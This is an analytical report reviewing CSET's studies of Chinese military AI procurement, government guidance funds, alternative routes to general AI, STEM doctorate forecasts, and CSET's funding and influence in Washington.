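The comparison starts in May because CSET is missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023. CSET writes that this gap prevents definitive conclusions about the trend, but on the next page it writes that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI purchases. The figures support an increase in published notices between those two periods. CSET gives no total for all PLA purchases, so it is unclear whether AI's share of them grew.

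The 2,090 notices that state a value total $535.5 million. The other 767 give no price, and secret contracts are missing. Unlike the 2021 study, *Pulling Back the Curtain* wisely does not estimate total spending from its sample.

The 2021 team found about 43 AI contracts a month in 2020, and CSET found 156 a month in late 2024. Some of that increase is probably real, but the counts are not directly comparable because the later study searched for several hundred terms instead of 14 and used a wider definition of AI. State-owned companies and other bodies outside the service branches also awarded most of the public contracts in the 2020 sample, while the PLA itself was usually the buyer in the later one.

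The 61 percent and 72 percent figures for the private share of suppliers measure different things, so they don't show a rise. The first covers all suppliers and was calculated after checking ownership records. The second covers only suppliers with at least two contracts and relies mainly on what companies say about themselves. CSET says it took this approach because it was more interested in whether the PLA was using new kinds of suppliers than in separating private companies from state-owned ones. The closed company databases would also have made ownership harder to check, but CSET doesn't give that as its reason.

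Even the concentration of contracts is hard to compare across studies. No supplier in the 2020 sample won more than four contracts, but that study did not combine subsidiaries in the same way.

The public market in 2023–2024 still looked much as it had in 2020, with the PLA buying many small AI-related products from many small companies. The average stated contract value was about $240,000 in 2020 and $256,000 in 2023–2024. In both periods, roughly two-thirds of the private or nontraditional suppliers had been founded in about 2010 or later.

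### What did the PLA ask for?

Award notices often contain little detail about the product, so CSET turned to requests for proposals (RFPs) for its next study. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of them from 2023 and 2024. They include early announcements of planned purchases as well as formal tenders. One purchase can produce both, so there may be fewer projects than documents.

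GPT-4.1-mini translated every document into English. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and went back to the Chinese text to check the translations. Among the requests they describe are:

- decision-support systems that would gather news, social media and business data to predict political tensions or unrest;
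- software to follow ships by combining data from several kinds of sensors, and to recognize submarines from sonar;
- a deepfake system with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, which could replace the faces of people in videos;
- a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

The PLA's less dramatic requests included better forecasts of fog and tides, tools to translate Ukrainian documents, and software to find out whether phone users had been gambling. The researchers could not tell whether these users were soldiers or civilians. One order for a security system included over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

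The RFPs strengthen the case for two predictions in "Harnessed Lightning", about undersea warfare and jamming, that had little support in the 2020 contracts. The newer requests include sonar recognition, better torpedo homing, underwater temperature prediction and tools for interfering with satellite communications. They are much better evidence than the 2020 contracts that the PLA wants to counter American submarines and satellites. They can't show that the PLA's interest has grown since 2020, because RFPs and contract awards are different kinds of documents and the Wish List has no counts to compare.

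Probasco and colleagues deliberately left out counts by use. They thought numbers could mislead because some RFPs were too vague to classify and others covered several uses. That is a fair concern, but they could have counted a request under every use it mentioned and put the vague ones in a separate group. Instead, they write of a "persistent focus" on maritime surveillance and a "preponderance" of requests for deepfakes and related tools, so a reader can't tell whether either phrase means a dozen requests or several hundred.

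The finding about speed has the same problem. The executive summary says that "most" RFPs had small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months, but the report later says that "many" had short schedules. Probasco and colleagues take these schedules as a sign of rapid experimentation. That is plausible for an unusual drone-control system, but six months may be a normal delivery time for cameras or ordinary software.

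Many RFPs also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies. The report cites requests for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023, as evidence that the rule has exceptions. But DeepSeek's models are openly available, so an older company could install one for the PLA and satisfy the rule.

The Wish List quotes RFPs without citing them. The researchers explain that the documents are sensitive and no longer online, and they invite readers with questions to contact them. Protecting the sources may be necessary, but it means an outsider can't read the rest of a request, check the original Chinese, find out which unit issued it, or look for a later contract. For the 2021 study, by contrast, CSET released all 343 notices.

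The more alarming findings most need checking against the original Chinese. In the requests about space, the researchers could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital calculations. The word they translate as "target" (目标) can also mean an object to be detected, with no plan to attack it. Requests about network security rarely mentioned AI. Probasco and colleagues disclose these doubts and say they leaned toward including such cases. The Wish List is therefore a good guide to the range of things the PLA wants, but a poor guide to how much of it is AI.

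It also has no information on whether the products worked or whether the PLA adopted them.

### The obstacles Chinese experts describe

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty were by people in the PLA or its academies, and 16 by people in the defense industry. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead.

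Their complaints are often practical. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and exercises are a poor substitute. An industry official said Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones. Others described drones whose data links were too slow or easy to jam, underwater vehicles that could barely communicate, and equipment built without common standards. They also worried that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face.

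Several of these problems reappear in the Wish List as things the PLA wanted to buy, such as software to clean up weak sensor signals, fuse data from different sources and connect drones. An RFP can therefore be a sign of weakness as much as strength, since a navy that asks for help finding submarines presumably isn't satisfied with its current methods.

The articles' writers may not have known about secret programs, or may have avoided criticizing the PLA, so Bresnick sometimes treated a recommendation as evidence of a weakness, though people also recommend improvements to things that already work. The articles are old, too, and their complaints that AI cannot reason or handle abstract ideas predate the language models the PLA has since requested. Better models still won't fix a poor sonar sensor or supply data from a war China has not fought.

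The study also supports CSET's point about closed data. Bresnick used a copy of CNKI's records from March 30, 2023, just as the restrictions were beginning, and found Chinese experts who were less impressed by the PLA than many Americans were. The China Project did not list journal articles among the lost material, so researchers may still be able to repeat this kind of study.

In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Bresnick wrote that the PLA's difficulties also included dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff and centralized decision-making. He thought it was impossible to know which country was ahead in military AI.

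### Do other studies agree?

CSET has promised more papers from the RFPs. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* previewed work on language models and computer chips that they expected to publish in the coming months. Neither paper was among the recent reports on CSET's website in early October.

The preview extends the evidence into 2025 and is easier to check than the Wish List because it dates most of its examples. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are under US export controls, to use with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In August another unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. McFaul and Bresnick have seen hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware, but say they cannot tell how much of it the PLA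 uses. They are less careful about language models, writing that the PLA "is deploying those models" when the documents they describe are requests.

Other researchers have found similar demand. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, reports dozens of PLA procurement documents in six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters did its own search and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, according to the version of its story in BusinessWorld.

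The largest independent study, Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), uses more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 to trace a network of 374 organizations, including PLA units, universities, shell companies and middlemen. More than 540 of the records specify a chip model. Costello's employer, the data company WireScreen, announced the study under the title *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same 540 cases as requests, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800, which would make them evidence of demand rather than delivery.

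The security company Recorded Future (2025) found a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defense institute proposed training a military language model on satellite imagery, intercepted signals and reports from human sources. This supports CSET's finding that the PLA wants AI for intelligence work, though a patent application doesn't show that anyone built the system.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published their own investigation of Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the investigation cites a July 10 notice for a cyber training facility where DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

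McFaul and Bresnick had already described a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province that also involved DeepSeek and a cyber training facility and used the same two phrases. The PLA may have advertised one project twice, or one unit may have copied another's wording. Without the original documents, a reader can't tell whether the committees found a second case or the same one.

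## What has CSET found about China's AI policy and talent, and how has its work influenced Washington?

The PLA buys AI from civilian companies and universities as well as from the defense industry, so its prospects depend partly on how well China funds technology and trains scientists, both of which CSET has studied.

### Government guidance funds

A government guidance fund (政府引导基金) is an investment fund that officials set up both to make a profit and to build up an industry they favor, such as AI or chips. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, explain how one usually works:

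1. A central, provincial or city agency creates the fund, sets a fundraising target and puts in some public money.
2. It looks for other investors, from whom it typically hopes to get 70 to 80 percent of the total. It may offer to absorb their losses.
3. A manager, who may come from the government or from a professional firm, invests the money in companies and factories, or in smaller funds that do so.

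Officials hope that investors with their own money at stake will choose better projects than a ministry handing out subsidies.

By early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds, with combined targets of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). They had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43 percent. Some of the shortfall may have been temporary, because many of the funds were only a few years old. Some of the money they did raise sat idle. National auditors checked a sample of provincial venture capital funds in 2018 and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. Guidance funds can also invest in each other, so the totals may count some money twice.

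Luong and colleagues found that much of the outside money, which Chinese officials call "social capital" (社会资本), comes from state-owned companies and banks. Foreign readers could easily take the term to mean private money. In four provincial funds in Shandong, the government and provincial state-owned enterprises supplied about 80 percent of the capital. The state tobacco company owned 14 percent of the national chip fund. State investors have less reason to be selective. A former senior official explained that they carry little political responsibility for losses in a guidance fund because they were following government policy.

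The funds also tended to avoid young companies, even though many of the funds were supposed to help them. According to a state financial news outlet, only a quarter of the funds' 2018 investments went to seed-stage or start-up companies. Many regions set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies, and some managers then picked projects that barely met the rules.

Luong and colleagues still advise against dismissing the funds. They think the model very likely works better than direct state ownership or cash handouts, and some funds had hired professional managers and were raising and investing large sums. Their evidence comes from hundreds of Chinese audits, news stories, interviews and consultants' reports. These are good sources on what went wrong in particular funds but a poor guide to how common each problem was, because auditors look for problems. The totals come from Zero2IPO,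 a Chinese research firm. A later academic study, *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, relies mainly on the same firm's data, so it can't independently confirm the totals.

### Does China have other routes to general AI?

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang study China's pursuit of general AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. They wrote about China's several paths to it in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022). They argue that American companies have invested heavily in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, while China also funds research on robots, simulated worlds and networks modeled on the brain, so it will have alternatives under way if language models stall.

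*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by leading Chinese scientists. Zhu Songchun, a former UCLA professor who directs a general AI institute in Beijing, compares China's language models to climbing Mount Everest to reach the moon. Tang Jie, the founder of the language model company Zhipu, expects bigger models to keep improving but thinks human-level AI must also be "embodied in the world". Tang's doubts are more persuasive because he builds language models himself, whereas Zhu founded his institute on the premise that they are a dead end.

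Official plans point the same way, though less strongly. In a 2023 plan, Beijing's city government called for "exploring new paths" to general AI, including brain-inspired systems and robots, but this was one of five items in its section, and the other four were about large models. In 2024 the city's Haidian district, home to more than 1,300 AI companies, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI, which learns by interacting with its surroundings.

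The researchers also searched for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic and listed 24 of the rest as examples of work on the models' weaknesses. Several of the 24, with titles on fine-tuning and prompts, are about improving language models, so they offer little evidence of a different route to general AI. The researchers also didn't run a matching search for American papers, so the results can't show that Chinese scientists explore alternatives more than Americans do.

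The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, 通用人工智能, can mean human-level AI or general-purpose AI, and Beijing's plan applied it to large models. An official who promises to develop it may mean something like ChatGPT. Hannas and Chang put the term first among the misconceptions they discuss in an interview, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*.

Their most detailed case is the inland city of Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes how the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute and Huawei are putting AI into local industry there. An institute led by Peking University is also building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which software agents stand in for people. Its developers say it can contain millions of agents and help officials predict a policy's effects or monitor crowd movements. Hannas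 and colleagues believe the AI is meant to learn from this activity and gradually become more general, guided by values the Communist Party has chosen.

Most of the evidence comes from the developers and the city government, who have good reason to make the project sound impressive. A working simulator would be useful for surveillance even if it never led to general AI. Hannas and colleagues also cite a January 2025 funding guide from China's National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation of state backing for the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulations with many agents but doesn't mention Wuhan or a model of society. The first project relies on Zidong Taichu, a large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters, so the Wuhan effort also depends partly on large models.

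Other observers think China cares more about using AI than about reaching general AI first. CSET replied, in an article quoted by the blog dailyplanet, that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but "has by no means de-emphasized" general AI. A government can do both, so the two views are compatible. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* confirms that prominent Chinese experts have doubts about language models, but some are complaining about hype in general. Mei Hong, a Peking University professor, warned that people exaggerate isolated successes and promise too much.

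China clearly funds more than one approach to AI, but how much it spends on each is unknown, so it's hard to say whether the alternatives are a serious hedge or a minor effort. Some of the scientists' criticisms are also weaker now, because language models reason far better than they did in 2024.

### Counting doctorates

CSET's best-known talent study, *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021), forecast how many doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) China and the United States would each award by 2025. For China, the researchers used the number of students starting a doctorate. In the past, about 93 students had graduated for every 100 who started six years earlier, so the 83,134 who started in 2019 implied about 77,000 graduates in 2025. The United States has no equivalent count of new students, so the researchers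 assumed that the number of graduates would grow by 2.85 percent a year, as enrollment had.

The size of China's lead depends on which fields count:

| Fields | US, 2019 | China, 2019 | US, 2025 (projected) | China, 2025 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM with health sciences | 33,759 | 49,498 | 39,959 | 77,179 |
| STEM without health sciences | 30,609 | 39,830 | 35,622 | 59,053 |
| Science and engineering, with social sciences | 43,398 | 41,890 | 49,538 | 61,326 |

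CSET based its headline on the first row, in which China awards nearly twice as many doctorates as the United States. In the last row, China's lead is only 24 percent.

The forecast for China was too low. China awarded 97,200 doctorates in all fields in 2024 (*2024 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2025)) and 112,900 in 2025 (*2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026)), according to its education ministry. In 2019, about 79 percent of Chinese doctorates were in STEM. If that share has held, China awarded about 77,000 STEM doctorates in 2024, a year ahead of the forecast, and about 89,000 in 2025. Zwetsloot and colleagues had warned that their estimate might be conservative, because most Chinese students were finishing in three to five years rather than six.

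China's lead will probably keep growing. Its universities admitted 201,600 doctoral students in 2025, 18 percent more than in 2024. If 93 percent of them finish, China will award about 187,000 doctorates in all fields around 2031. US universities awarded 58,131 in 2024, barely more than the year before, according to the federal statistics agency NCSES.

Direct comparisons of the two countries use data that is a few years older. ITIF's *America’s Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) gives 50,970 STEM doctorates for China and 33,820 for the United States in 2022, apparently excluding health sciences. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) gives China a much narrower lead in science and engineering doctorates, with 53,000 in 2022 compared with 45,000 in the United States in 2023. Both sets of figures are roughly in line with CSET's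 projections for those definitions.

The number of doctorates is a poor measure of their quality, so Zwetsloot and colleagues tried to judge quality from where the students were enrolled. About 80 percent of Chinese doctorates came from universities run by the central government, which are generally the better ones. The researchers also say that these universities accounted for most of the recent growth, but the figure was only 65 percent, so their share of new students was falling. Evidence on graduates' jobs was spotty. Some studies suggested that most Chinese doctoral graduates did little or no research at work, but the same is true of more than half of American ones.

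CSET projected that China would produce more than three times as many STEM doctorates as the United States if foreign students at American universities were excluded. Excluding them is a poor way to measure American talent, because the National Science Board found that about two-thirds of science and engineering graduates on temporary visas were still in the country ten years later. Adding two-thirds of the foreign graduates back to CSET's projection reduces China's lead to a little over two to one. Foreign students matter even more in computing, where they earned 61 percent of American doctorates in 2024.

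These totals cover everything from crop science to medicine, so they are only loosely related to AI. CSET's newer tool, PATHWISE, launched in 2025, shows where AI and cybersecurity workers train and where employers want them. It comes from a team that focuses on the American workforce, and it doesn't count China's AI talent.

Knowing where graduates go to work is more useful for judging military risk. In *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* (2020), Ryan Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein used universities' employment reports to identify which ones sent graduates to China's defense companies. Recruitment was concentrated in the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with long-standing military ties. This finding lets officials look closely at a few universities instead of treating every Chinese student as a risk.

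### Who in Washington listens?

CSET's work gets a lot of press coverage. Axios' *China's STEM Ph.D. push* (2021) covered the doctorate forecast and quoted its warning that the gap could undermine American security. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive on the 2025 study of PLA suppliers. News coverage brings findings to officials' attention, but it doesn't show that they acted on them.

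Official citations are somewhat better evidence. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, cited CSET papers in its 2021 final report. But the commission had ties to CSET. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was a member, and the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, appears among CSET's donors for 2025.

Congress also invites CSET's staff to testify. In 2025, Toner spoke to a House Judiciary subcommittee about trade secrets in AI, and Hannas spoke to the Senate Small Business Committee about how China acquires foreign technology. According to its annual report, CSET's researchers also briefed congressional staff and American and allied government agencies. An invitation to testify shows that lawmakers consider someone worth hearing, but committees often choose witnesses who will support their existing views.

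CSET's most direct route into government is probably through its former staff. Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan all joined the White House in 2021 after working at CSET, though it's difficult to separate their influence from that of CSET's research. In the other direction, Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, joined CSET's new advisory board in 2025.

In October 2025 CSET held a conference called "China's AI Leap", based partly on the supplier study. The keynote speaker was John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China. CSET calls the study the conference's "lynchpin" and says that it "informed congressional oversight efforts" on exports of advanced chips to China. This is the clearest claim of influence for the China research, but CSET makes it in a report to donors and doesn't name a letter, hearing or bill. CSET is more specific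 about its biotechnology work, which it says informed the final recommendations of a national commission that it names.

Moolenaar's appearance shows that CSET has access to a powerful committee, but not that the study changed his mind. He was already a critic of chip sales to China.

Owen Daniels of CSET told BBC News that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan contained promising ideas that CSET had recommended. Daniels did not say that the White House got them from CSET, and other groups may have recommended them too. None of this evidence ties a particular export rule to a CSET study.

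### Who pays, and does the work exaggerate the threat?

CSET started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Toner had worked at the foundation. Critics say that one foundation's fears gained outsized influence in Washington through the experts it paid for.

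CSET says it accepts money only from donors who respect its intellectual independence. Its donor list for 2025 doesn't include Open Philanthropy, although money from an earlier grant could last for several years. The largest donors were Google.org and Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. Apple and the defense contractor Leidos each gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000.

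These donors have their own interests. A defense contractor may benefit if Washington worries more about the PLA, while Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. McFaul and Bresnick still argued for limiting China's access to those chips, so there is no sign that Nvidia's small gift influenced CSET's work. It is also unclear which way Open Philanthropy's money would have pushed the China research, since people who fear a reckless AI race have good reason not to exaggerate how fast China is moving.

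The complaint that CSET's counts make China look more threatening is better founded. People who quote a total of contracts or doctorates tend to leave out the qualifications, and CSET's researchers sometimes do too. In a Foreign Policy article about the supplier study, McFaul and Bresnick wrote that Beijing had already turned military-civil fusion from a goal into a fact, but their own data showed that state-owned enterprises still received most of the recorded money among the suppliers they classified.

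But much of CSET's research makes China look less formidable. The guidance fund study found waste and idle money in funds with a trillion-dollar headline total, and Bresnick's study of Chinese military journals found experts who thought the PLA was behind. Zwetsloot and colleagues described foreign students as a strategic advantage for the United States, while acknowledging possible security risks. Zwetsloot and Zachary Arnold, who cowrote the guidance fund study, also argued publicly against banning Chinese STEM students, saying that turning away foreign talent hampers American innovation.
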